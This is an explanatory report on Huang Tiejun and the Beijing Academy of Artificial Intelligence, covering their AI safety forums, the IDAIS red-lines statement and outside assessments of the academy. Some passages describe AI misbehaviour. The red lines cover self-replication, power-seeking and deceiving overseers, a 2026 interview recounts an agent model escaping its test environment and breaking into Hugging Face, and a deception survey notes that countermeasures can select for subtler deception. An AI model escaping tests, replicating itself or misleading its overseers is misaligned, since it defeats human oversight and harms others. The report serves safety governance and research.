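# Huang Tiejun and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in China's AI safety community and US–China dialogue

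## Who is Huang Tiejun, and what is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence?

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a computer scientist at Peking University and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI, also known as the Zhiyuan Institute, is a non-profit, state-backed laboratory that opened in 2018 and built some of China's first large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It also became a meeting place for Chinese and Western researchers, who discussed severe risks from AI at its yearly conference and at the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which senior scientists from both sides agree on joint statements. A year later, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which stops suppliers from sending it US-controlled technology without a licence.

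Huang, born in November 1970, works on visual information processing and brain-inspired computing, according to his laboratory biography, Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*. One of his interests is a camera chip that copies the primate retina. He looks to biology for designs in nearly everything he has said about the future of AI.

### The laboratory

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the city's mayor, Chen Jining, attended, as Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. Deng writes that the governments of Beijing and of Haidian, the city's university district, support and direct the academy. Some accounts also list the science ministry as a funder, but Deng mentions no ministry money. A vice-minister, Li Meng, spoke at the first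 BAAI conference in October 2019, which shows that the ministry had ties to the academy but not that it provided funding.

The city's interest has lasted. Yin Yong spoke at that first conference as a vice-mayor and again at the 2025 opening as mayor, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

BAAI describes itself as a "private non-profit organization" on its profile at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while The Wire China, a business magazine, calls it a "state-run research institution". Both can be roughly right, since the first phrase is about legal form and the second is about who backs it. Still, "private" is a stretch for a body that works under the direction of a city government.

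Huang explained the purpose of a body like BAAI in an early 2026 interview, available in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He said a professor with an idea for a large system may need a year to find the money and the team, by which time the field has moved on. A company won't pay for much trial and error on an unproven method. BAAI has fairly steady funding and staff, so it can try such methods first, and companies follow with far more money if they succeed. According to Peking University's *News & Updates* (2025), Huang told the Beijing News in May 2025 that the firms coming out of BAAI were a by-product.

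The by-product made BAAI famous in China. Ren (2026), a reporter for the Economic Observer, writes in *智源黄铁军* that Huang put most of the academy's effort and money into large models in 2020, when most people in China knew nothing about them, and that the academy released Wudao 1.0 and Wudao 2.0 in the first half of 2021. Wudao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. No model had more at the time, although parameter counts are a poor guide to quality.

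Tang Jie, who led the Wudao project, founded the AI company Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, one of its scientists, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Ren also credits BAAI with training Liu Zhiyuan, a co-founder of ModelBest, and Zhu Jun, the founder of Shengshu. For this reason, Chinese journalists call BAAI the "Whampoa Academy" of Chinese AI, after the military school that trained officers for both the Nationalists and the Communists in the 1920s.

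By 2026 BAAI was concentrating on world models, which predict how a physical scene will unfold, and leaving proven methods to companies, according to the Beijing News's *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026). Its eighth conference, held that June, still drew more than 10,000 people in person, including researchers from Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕* (2026).

### Presidents and chairmen

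Sources disagree about who held which title at BAAI, and much of the disagreement comes from translation. A Chinese research institute has a *yuanzhang*, who runs it, and often a *lishizhang*, who chairs its council. English texts translate *yuanzhang* as "president", "dean" or "director" with little consistency.

The founding chairman was Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist who had held senior posts at Microsoft in China and then run the software company Kingsoft. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019) shows that he presided over the opening of the 2019 conference as chairman, and the newsletter ChinaTalk calls him "a founding chairman". Huang was president from the start. Wang Zhongyuan, who came from the video company Kuaishou, succeeded him in February 2024, according to LabIndex, an anonymous online directory. The exact month is poorly supported, but the Beijing News confirms the succession,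 naming Wang as president and Huang as chairman in June 2026.

The date when Huang succeeded Zhang as chairman is less clear. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a biography published by the organisers of a Singapore conference, lists Zhang as chairman of BAAI in its heading but as chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee in its text. LabIndex gives both men a chairman's title. The simplest explanation is that Zhang moved to the advisory post and Huang became chairman around the time Wang arrived, but the timing is a guess. Huang's laboratory page at Peking University still lists him as president, which is out of date. The latest firm date for him as chairman is 13 June 2026, when he gave a closing speech at that year's conference.

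### What Huang thinks about dangerous AI

In 2015, well before today's chatbots, Huang published an essay on the "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his case. He saw no fundamental barrier to approximating a brain, physically or in simulation. He argued that such a machine would run on faster hardware than neurons, never need to stop, cooperate with others at any scale and improve its own design. He thought people would know within ten years whether machines could surpass them.

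He mostly looked forward to it, suggesting that a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and that people might merge into its further evolution. He acknowledged that this could be too optimistic and that it "remains to be seen" whether angels or devils would appear. He closed with his own classical Chinese translation of Alan Turing's line that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done. He used the same line in his closing speech in June 2026.

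The warnings became more systematic in 2021, when Huang was the sixth of seven authors of a paper in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can do the whole range of things human minds do. They traced the danger to three sources:

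- models that nobody can interpret, so that people cannot tell why a system does what it does;
- algorithms and hardware that are unreliable;
- an "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control.

They proposed assessing a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. During research, they said, scientists should verify the underlying theory, make models interpretable, strictly limit the system's basic values and standardise the technology. For the period after people start using AGI, they recommended preventing security problems caused by humans, selecting the system's motives and giving it human values. They also wanted more international cooperation.

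Logogram counts this paper among the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers and finds that the three sources match a Western scheme (assurance, robustness and specification) fairly well. The paper's details are weaker. It describes "consciousness" in one place as a useful capacity for learning to learn, and in another as what lets a machine escape human control. Liu and colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, but a paragraph later they call the task extremely difficult and fall back on copying a whole brain. The paper holds up as an early statement that loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system) is a real problem, but not as an engineering plan.

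Gao Wen, the paper's last-listed author, had led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the Politburo in 2018. The Wire China credits him with an influential 2021 paper on the potentially catastrophic consequences of unchecked AGI, which is very probably the same paper.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Logogram, Huang signed it. In a mid-2025 interview, he said the letter was why GPT-5 had still not come out. Logogram rightly calls this implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, its first "reasoning" model.

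In the same interview, the interviewer asked Huang whether advancing AI capabilities contradicted advancing safety. He answered that you don't blunt a spear because it might be too sharp; you build a stronger shield. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for spear and shield, so his answer was also a pun.) This sounds like the opposite of a pause, though the two views are just about compatible, since a six-month pause would not reduce existing capabilities. But his emphasis had shifted from slowing AI development to building defences faster.

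By June 2026, Huang doubted that the defences could ever amount to control. Sina Finance's *北大教授黄铁军* (2026) reported that when he was asked at the BAAI conference how to keep AI agents within bounds and beneficial, he replied that words like "control" and "ensure" were probably unrealistic. He proposed instead a "rational world" in which people and machines ask each other for reasons, as a patient asks a doctor to explain a recommendation. He compared humanity and AI to parents and children, who quarrel but cannot part. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who was also on stage, did not entirely agree and pointed out that people had been frightened of fire too.

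A day later Huang sounded more reassuring. When reporters asked about robots and agents acting in the physical world, he said nobody would let machines act on their own, their behaviour had to stay within rules, and people could monitor and interrupt every step. But in the same session, reported in Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he called self-evolving AI "feasible but uncontrollable", while advising against playing up the danger. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the reassurance may have been about the robots of the next few years and the doubt about what comes later.

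His own timetable supports that reading. Huang first presented it at the 2024 conference, and Huanqiu reports his restatement of it in 2026:

| Level | What the machine is like | What Huang expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below humans in cognition | Already past; the main risk was misuse |
| 1 | Superhuman in cognition | Happening now; people can "lie flat" or learn to trust rationally |
| 2 | Superhuman in body as well | Around 2035; beyond people's physical control |
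| 3 | Conscious | The "rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Self-aware | Humans may become a secondary species |
| 5 | Free of human knowledge and brain design | AGI may explore the universe alone |

This document is odd for the chairman of a laboratory that is trying to build general-purpose robots. Huang hopes for machines that surpass people, thinks they may demote people, and works to bring them closer. The contrast is sharpest on whether researchers need to understand the systems they build. In 2021 he and his co-authors put uninterpretable models first among the sources of danger and asked for sound theory at the research stage. In the early 2026 interview he called the demand for a full explanation of how large models work "a typical bookish mindset". He argued that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out aerodynamics, and that AI researchers should likewise build first and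 explain later. He considered principles useful but said they "should not be a prerequisite". He added that he used to think otherwise and had liberated himself from that view.

An aeroplane that nobody understands can crash, but it cannot take control from people, as the machines in Huang's own Levels 2 to 4 might. The best defence of his position is probably that he believes these machines are coming whoever builds them, and that they could carry civilisation further than people can alone (he has called AGI its "guardian" and "expander"). In that case, he can consistently build them and warn about them, provided somebody also develops protections. Huang has called for spending as much on the risks as on development, but doubts that this will happen. It has not happened at BAAI, which Logogram does not count as a major producer of safety research.

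The warnings may still be sincere. Most of the remarks that Logogram collected come from speeches and articles in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners.

### Other Chinese institutions

More of the safety work happens at Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI's state-backed counterpart under Zhou Bowen, whose researchers do much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Tsinghua University has Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who has long warned about unreliable systems, and Xue Lan, a government adviser who directs its Institute for AI International Governance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and reports on the Chinese safety community in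 English.

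## How did BAAI bring Chinese and Western AI safety researchers together?

BAAI's first project of this kind involved only Chinese institutions. In May 2019, six months after it opened, BAAI convened Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry body that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to produce the Beijing AI Principles. Most of the text is about making AI beneficial in general, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (an American think tank), highlights two passages on severe risks. In these, the drafters called for "continuous efforts" to make AI systems more controllable and "continuous research" on the risks of AGI and of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such promises are easy to make because nobody can tell when they have been broken, but few people in China were discussing these risks at all in 2019.

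In 2021, Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping AI under human control. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was involved in nearly every later stage of BAAI's engagement with Western researchers.

### Safety forums at the BAAI conference

Concordia AI found in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) that severe risks from advanced AI were too rarely discussed before 2023 to get a dedicated discussion at either of China's top two AI conferences, BAAI's and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That changed on 10 June 2023, when BAAI's conference included a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

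*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI staff Zhou, Ng and Tse, states that Concordia co-hosted the forum. It mentions this in a single line about the organisation's achievements, so it's unclear who chose the speakers or sent the invitations.

The programme in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving his first speech to a Chinese audience. Russell would then talk with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, would close the day. Russell was most worried about the apparently unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Some speakers appeared only by video, which made it easier to assemble so many prominent people.

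China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* lists Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at the science ministry, among the speakers at the opening. Five months later, Wu represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

BAAI held another safety forum in June 2024. Speakers over the two years also included Chris Olah of Anthropic, who studies what happens inside neural networks, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* mentions sessions on scalable oversight, which means helping people judge the work of systems too complex to check unaided. Speakers also discussed responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests its models for severe risks and adds protections to match. These topics were much more specific than anything in the 2019 principles.

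At the same conference, the CEOs of four Chinese start-ups gave their views on safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) summarises in its review of the previous year. Baichuan's CEO compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's CEO raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhipu's CEO pointed to the company's international safety commitments, and ModelBest's CEO discussed only the risks of putting models into robots and users' devices. Founders of all these companies except Baichuan had previously been involved with BAAI, which must have helped to get them on stage.

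In the same review, Concordia AI lists its own forum at the Shanghai conference that July but mentions no role in BAAI's 2024 safety forum. Its documented role is therefore in the 2023 forum.

### How the International Dialogues work

IDAIS began as a project outside BAAI. Four scientists convened the first meeting, on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford: Russell, Yao, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. The research group FAR.AI organised it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk as a FAR.AI project, has hosted the later meetings with local partners. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate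 AI laboratories.

The 2024 meetings followed a similar plan. On the first day, scientists and governance experts discussed the risks, each other's research and possible regulation, and wrote a joint statement based on the discussion. On the second day, they presented the statement to people with more power than they had. IDAIS does not explain in its accounts who writes the first draft or how participants settle disagreements over wording.

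Participants sign as individuals and can attend without signing. More than 20 experts came to Oxford, but only some of them signed the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang heads. The signatories called for coordinated global action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from creating unacceptable risks.

### The Beijing meeting of March 2024

BAAI became the Safe AI Forum's partner for the second meeting, on 10–11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. Hinton, Bengio and Yao attended, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, a governance scholar then at the University of Toronto. The first day's technical and governance talks ended with agreement on a list of red lines, things AI systems should never do, according to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

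The next day the scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials, whom it does not name, "expressed enthusiasm". The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes".

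That may be a bit generous, since an official can like a proposal without adopting it. The phrase was also not new to the Chinese leadership, as Zhou, Ng and Tse note, because Premier Li Qiang had talked about red lines for AI at Davos in January. Li visited BAAI around the time of the Beijing meeting. In the public materials from that visit and another official's tour of AI laboratories, Zhou, Ng and Tse found only one brief reference to AI safety, on a slide that BAAI had prepared for Li. So BAAI had access to the top of the government, but apparently used it mostly for things other than safety.

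AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, counted 24 signatories, including British government officials. IDAIS's website now lists 25 Beijing signatories, none with a British government post, so the list has probably changed since. The newsletter found it most striking that Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, had signed, as neither had previously expressed major concerns about such risks. It also noted that the statement has no binding requirements, so neither company had committed itself to anything. Li signed in a personal capacity.

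Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, told reporters that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety, according to Silicon UK. The agreement is less remarkable because many of the participants had already warned about AI in public.

### The five red lines

The full text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and agreed that no AI system should do any of the following:

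1. *Replicate or improve itself autonomously.* A system may not copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and this includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. The "and" makes the rule strict: if a person gives permission and then leaves the system to get on with it, the system still crosses the line.
2. *Seek power.* A system may not act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This is the vaguest of the five, because the signatories did not define "unduly", and an AI agent needs some access and resources to do almost any job.
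3. *Help with weapons.* A system may not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. To test this, an evaluator has to know how far the same person would have got without the AI.
4. *Carry out cyberattacks.* A system may not autonomously execute attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A model that helps a human hacker write the attack stays within the rule.
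5. *Deceive its overseers.* A system may not consistently cause its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines. Ordinary lying doesn't count. The rule protects the tests, which are worthless if the system under test can fool the tester.

The weapons rule mostly covers what people do with AI, and the other four cover what AI does by itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) later used the same two categories to explain red lines in general, and mentioned the Beijing statement as an earlier treatment of the idea.

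To enforce the list, the signatories also proposed that governments immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They wanted national regulators to adopt matching rules, and countries to get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met the standard. This last proposal was drastic, since it would restrict trade with any country that left its laboratories unregulated, and no body existed to carry out the audits.

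They wanted methods for detecting a crossed line to be ready before there was a real risk of crossing one. They put the burden on developers to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that a system would stay within the lines. They also asked for visiting-researcher programmes and joint conferences, and for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

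Speaking for himself later that month, Zhang Hongjiang supported a lower spending minimum of 10 or 15 per cent, according to AI Safety in China. He compared this with the nuclear power equipment industry, which he said spends 95 per cent of its research budget on safety.

Cheng (2026), a reporter for the business outlet Yicai, wrote in *专访张宏江* that by September 2026 Zhang feared AI had already crossed some of the lines. He was thinking of the OpenAI agent model that escaped from its test environment that July and broke into Hugging Face. He was concerned because nobody had designed the model to do harm, not because of the amount of damage. The cyberattack rule, read literally, does depend on the amount of damage, so it's debatable whether the break-in crossed that line. But if a model can escape from a test and attack another organisation without crossing it, the threshold looks too high.

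### Huang's part and Zhang's

The signatures on IDAIS's website show how three BAAI leaders divided the work:

| | Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | – | Signed | – |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Wang Zhongyuan | – | Signed | Signed |

Huang signed only the statement from the meeting that BAAI hosted. Zhang had been involved since the first meeting, five months before BAAI became a partner, and Cheng credits him with helping to draft the Beijing statement. Zhang, a former Microsoft executive, seems to have been BAAI's main contact with Western scientists. Signatures are an imperfect measure of involvement, though. Huang may have done a good deal to arrange the Beijing meeting, which would have been difficult to hold in BAAI's name without his approval as chairman.

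Huang's documented safety work from this period is more domestic. From October 2023 he represented BAAI as a vice-chair of an expert committee on AI security and governance under the China Cyberspace Security Association, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

The meetings also help to date the change of chairman. Tsinghua AIR described Zhang as an adviser to BAAI at the time of the Oxford meeting in October 2023, so he had probably given up the chair by then. FAR.AI called Huang the current chairman in March 2024.

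The Venice meeting, on 5–8 September 2024, had a different partner, the Berggruen Institute. Participants called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and more research on verifying such guarantees. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they also asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those on the Beijing list. The series has since continued in Shanghai and London.

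Singapore was another point of contact. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. Ong Chen Hui, of the country's media and technology regulator, signed the Venice statement, as did Wang. BAAI also reportedly worked with Singapore on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). This work is poorly documented, and it's unclear which models they tested or what they found.

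### Why hold unofficial talks, and why in Beijing?

IDAIS is a track 2 dialogue, meaning its participants are experts who do not formally represent their governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares it with the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Official talks between the US and Chinese governments in the same period led to a narrower commitment. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, and their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI. The 25 or so individuals in Beijing agreed on five prohibitions, international audits and a spending target, but had no power to put any of these into effect.

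People without official power can propose more adventurous ideas because they aren't committing a government to a negotiating position. If a professor suggests making market access depend on a foreign audit, officials can listen without having to accept or reject the idea. Track 2 talks can also include people who understand the technology, though most don't. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight AI dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only two focused on the most advanced systems. Most participants in such dialogues were foreign policy or military experts, and few were scientists.

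In his 2026 interview, Zhang himself described a weakness in the Cold War comparison. Nuclear tests leave physical traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, and a small number of state institutions carry out most of them. AI models are software built by many competing companies, so even if governments adopted the red lines, they would have trouble checking that everyone kept to them.

Having a Chinese host changed who took part. In Oxford, the signatories from Chinese institutions were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In Beijing, they also included Xue Lan, who advises the government; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; and four business leaders, including Zhang Peng and Li Hang. The location was probably not the only reason, since concern about AI was growing in China anyway. The Carnegie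 Endowment (2025) argues that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China by taking part in international forums, which prepared the way for CnAISDA, China's later counterpart to the AI safety institutes. But its examples are the Bletchley summit and an American open letter, not BAAI's meeting.

The list of Venice signatories helps to separate the two explanations. Fu and Xue signed again there, so they did not need a meeting in China in order to sign. None of the four business leaders signed in Venice, and the only signatory from a Chinese company was Zhipu's Tang Jie, who had led BAAI's Wudao project.

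## How important do outside analysts think BAAI is for AI safety?

Outside analysts value BAAI mostly for bringing people together, and much less for its safety research. The most systematic assessment is *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, from October 2024. At the time, Britain, the United States and several other countries had AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI for serious risks), but China did not. Elmgren and Guest looked for Chinese institutions that did similar work and that foreign institutes might want to approach.

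They began with English-language writing on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's reports. Then they searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou, pairing "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and diplomacy, and ran similar searches on Chinese government websites. To make the list, an institution had to do technical research, set standards or promote cooperation, as the British and American institutes do. It also had to be part of the government or close to it, which ruled out most companies and university groups. Five bodies looked most promising:

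| Institution | What it is | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Testing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Research, testing and international cooperation |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua | International cooperation |
| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | International cooperation |

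Elmgren and Guest found that BAAI did some work of all three kinds, but judged that its conference forums and its part in IDAIS were probably its most significant contributions to safety. Its work on standards was more limited. BAAI had contributed to at least three national standards. One was on compressing models, and two others were drafts that Elmgren and Guest could not obtain. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, also chaired an international working group on evaluating language models, which had safety as one of its four principles.

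They considered Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen less suitable for cooperation because of its close links to the Chinese military. They raised no such concern about BAAI, which the United States blacklisted five months later over alleged military work.

### What FlagEval tested

BAAI's own safety testing was part of FlagEval, an open-source platform that mainly measures how capable a model is. BAAI's July 2024 user manual lists 17 categories under "Safety and values", about seven of which are political. For example, a model should avoid harming the national image or undermining "the guiding position of Marxism". Under "family virtues", its answers should contribute to "thrifty household management".

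Other categories would be familiar to a Western tester. They cover content that could help with cyberattacks, content about crimes such as theft and fraud, physical and mental harm, leaks of private information, and discrimination.

The mixture is less strange in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. It also follows Chinese law, which since 2023 has required companies to assess their generative AI services, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). A platform without political tests would have been of limited use to a Chinese developer. The pressure to include such tests has probably increased since then. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research that found more and more political requirements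 in China's technical standards for generative AI.

FlagEval had no tests for loss of control, such as whether a model can manipulate people or copy itself to servers that its developer doesn't control. This gap was common in 2024, when Elmgren and Guest knew of only one safety institute, Britain's, that was developing such tests. But it was awkward for BAAI, which had hosted the Beijing meeting, whose first red line was self-replication, four months before the date of the manual. CAICT had at least made a crude start, with tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. BAAI may have added similar tests to FlagEval since.

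### The 2025 survey of AI deception

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., November 2025) is a large review of research on AI systems that mislead people, the subject of the fifth Beijing red line. Its 11 senior advisers included BAAI leaders Huang, Wang Zhongyuan and Zhang Hongjiang, as well as Andrew Yao and two Oxford professors. Two people from the Safe AI Forum and two from Concordia AI contributed, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave feedback. Many of these people knew one another from IDAIS.

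Under the survey's definition, an AI system deceives someone when its signal leads them to form a belief that differs from the system's own, they act reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the system or could. This separates deception from hallucination, in which a model gets something wrong but gains nothing from the mistake. It also avoids the question of whether a machine can intend to deceive. That improves on Huang's 2021 paper, which tied loss of control to "autonomous consciousness". But the definition still depends on something like a mind, because a tester has to work out what the system "believes".

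Chen and colleagues argue that deception emerges when training rewards it, the AI system is able to plan and carry it out, and something such as weak supervision triggers it. They also warn that countermeasures can work like natural selection, removing clumsy deception and leaving the kind that is harder to detect. This is a problem for Huang's advice to build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear, since some defenses may make the threat worse.

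The survey does little to change BAAI's standing as a research laboratory. It mostly reviews other people's experiments, and a "senior adviser" may do anything from giving detailed criticism to only lending a name. Nobody on the project team listed BAAI as an affiliation. Huang and Wang are listed under Peking University, and Zhang as an independent researcher. Huang had left BAAI off the 2021 paper too, so the American blacklisting can't fully explain the omission. He seems to write about safety as a professor, so it's hard to credit the laboratory with that work.

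### Elmgren's criticism

Elmgren was blunter about BAAI in his newsletter, Logogram. He saw no "practical allocation of resources at BAAI" to match Huang's call for stronger defences, and pointed to the academy's modest output of safety research.

Elmgren had a better opinion of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its director, Zhou Bowen, talks about an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Elmgren thought Zhou was "putting his money where his mouth is" by supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China.

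The laboratory's output supports this. By 2024 its researchers had published SALAD-Bench, a set of tests covering help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as well as psychological manipulation. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. The testers used the British safety institute's software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

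BAAI's job of building AI doesn't excuse it on safety, because Shanghai AI Laboratory has much the same job and safety is not its stated focus either.

Other objections to Elmgren are stronger. He gives no figures for BAAI's spending, so he is inferring the budget from the publications. He also points out that Shanghai's own work is uneven. He could see no obvious fundamental difference between ordinary training and the training of SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou presents as safe by design. A count of papers also leaves out BAAI's conferences and dialogues, which take money and staff time. Elmgren and Guest had rated these as BAAI's main contribution.

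Elmgren's own June 2025 study with Singer and Guest listed BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory as institutions that had done "substantial work on AI safety evaluations", although it described the quality as sometimes unclear. Their shorter AI Frontiers article a few months later credited only the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT with evaluating risks, and described BAAI as a convener and a hub for technical development. They seem to have been lukewarm at best about BAAI as a tester. On the evidence so far, Elmgren is right about BAAI's output and probably right about its spending, though the claim about spending is unproven.

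These assessments are also less independent than they look, so their agreement that BAAI is mainly a convener is closer to one well-informed opinion than to four. Elmgren contributed to all four, Guest contributed to three, and the 2024 study relied partly on reports from Concordia AI, which had co-hosted BAAI's first safety forum.

### The field in 2026

Chinese safety research has grown a great deal around BAAI. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems in the six months before May 2024. By mid-2026 Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The two counts may define safety papers differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

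The models have not become correspondingly safer. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported, based on its own monitoring platform, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Other institutions now have the prominent roles. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's invitation to companies to register for its first batch of safety assessments of 2026. Concordia AI published 12 newsletters and reports between late May and the end of October, whose headlines mention Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, DeepSeek and ByteDance but neither BAAI nor Huang. Headlines are a crude measure, and BAAI may well appear in the reports themselves, but an organisation at the centre of Chinese safety work would probably have been named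 in at least one headline.

### BAAI's place in CnAISDA

BAAI's conference was an early venue for discussing a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found no immediate sign that China might create one until June 2024, when Chinese and Western participants discussed safety on a panel at the conference. In response to comments from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea.

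The panel probably didn't prompt China's effort to create a national AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace the motivation to the founding of the British and American institutes in late 2023, and the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system a month after the panel. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. The result was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025.

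Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members:

- *Universities and research institutes:* Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- *State-backed laboratories:* BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- *Government think tanks:* CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

If Tsinghua's membership covers its governance institute, this list includes four of the five bodies recommended in the 2024 study and lacks only the standards committee.

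Tsinghua is at the centre of CnAISDA, which uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. Of the four people whom Singer and colleagues profile as its builders, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying work at Tsinghua and Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CnAISDA's wider list of named experts in May 2025 included Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan from BAAI, but not Huang.

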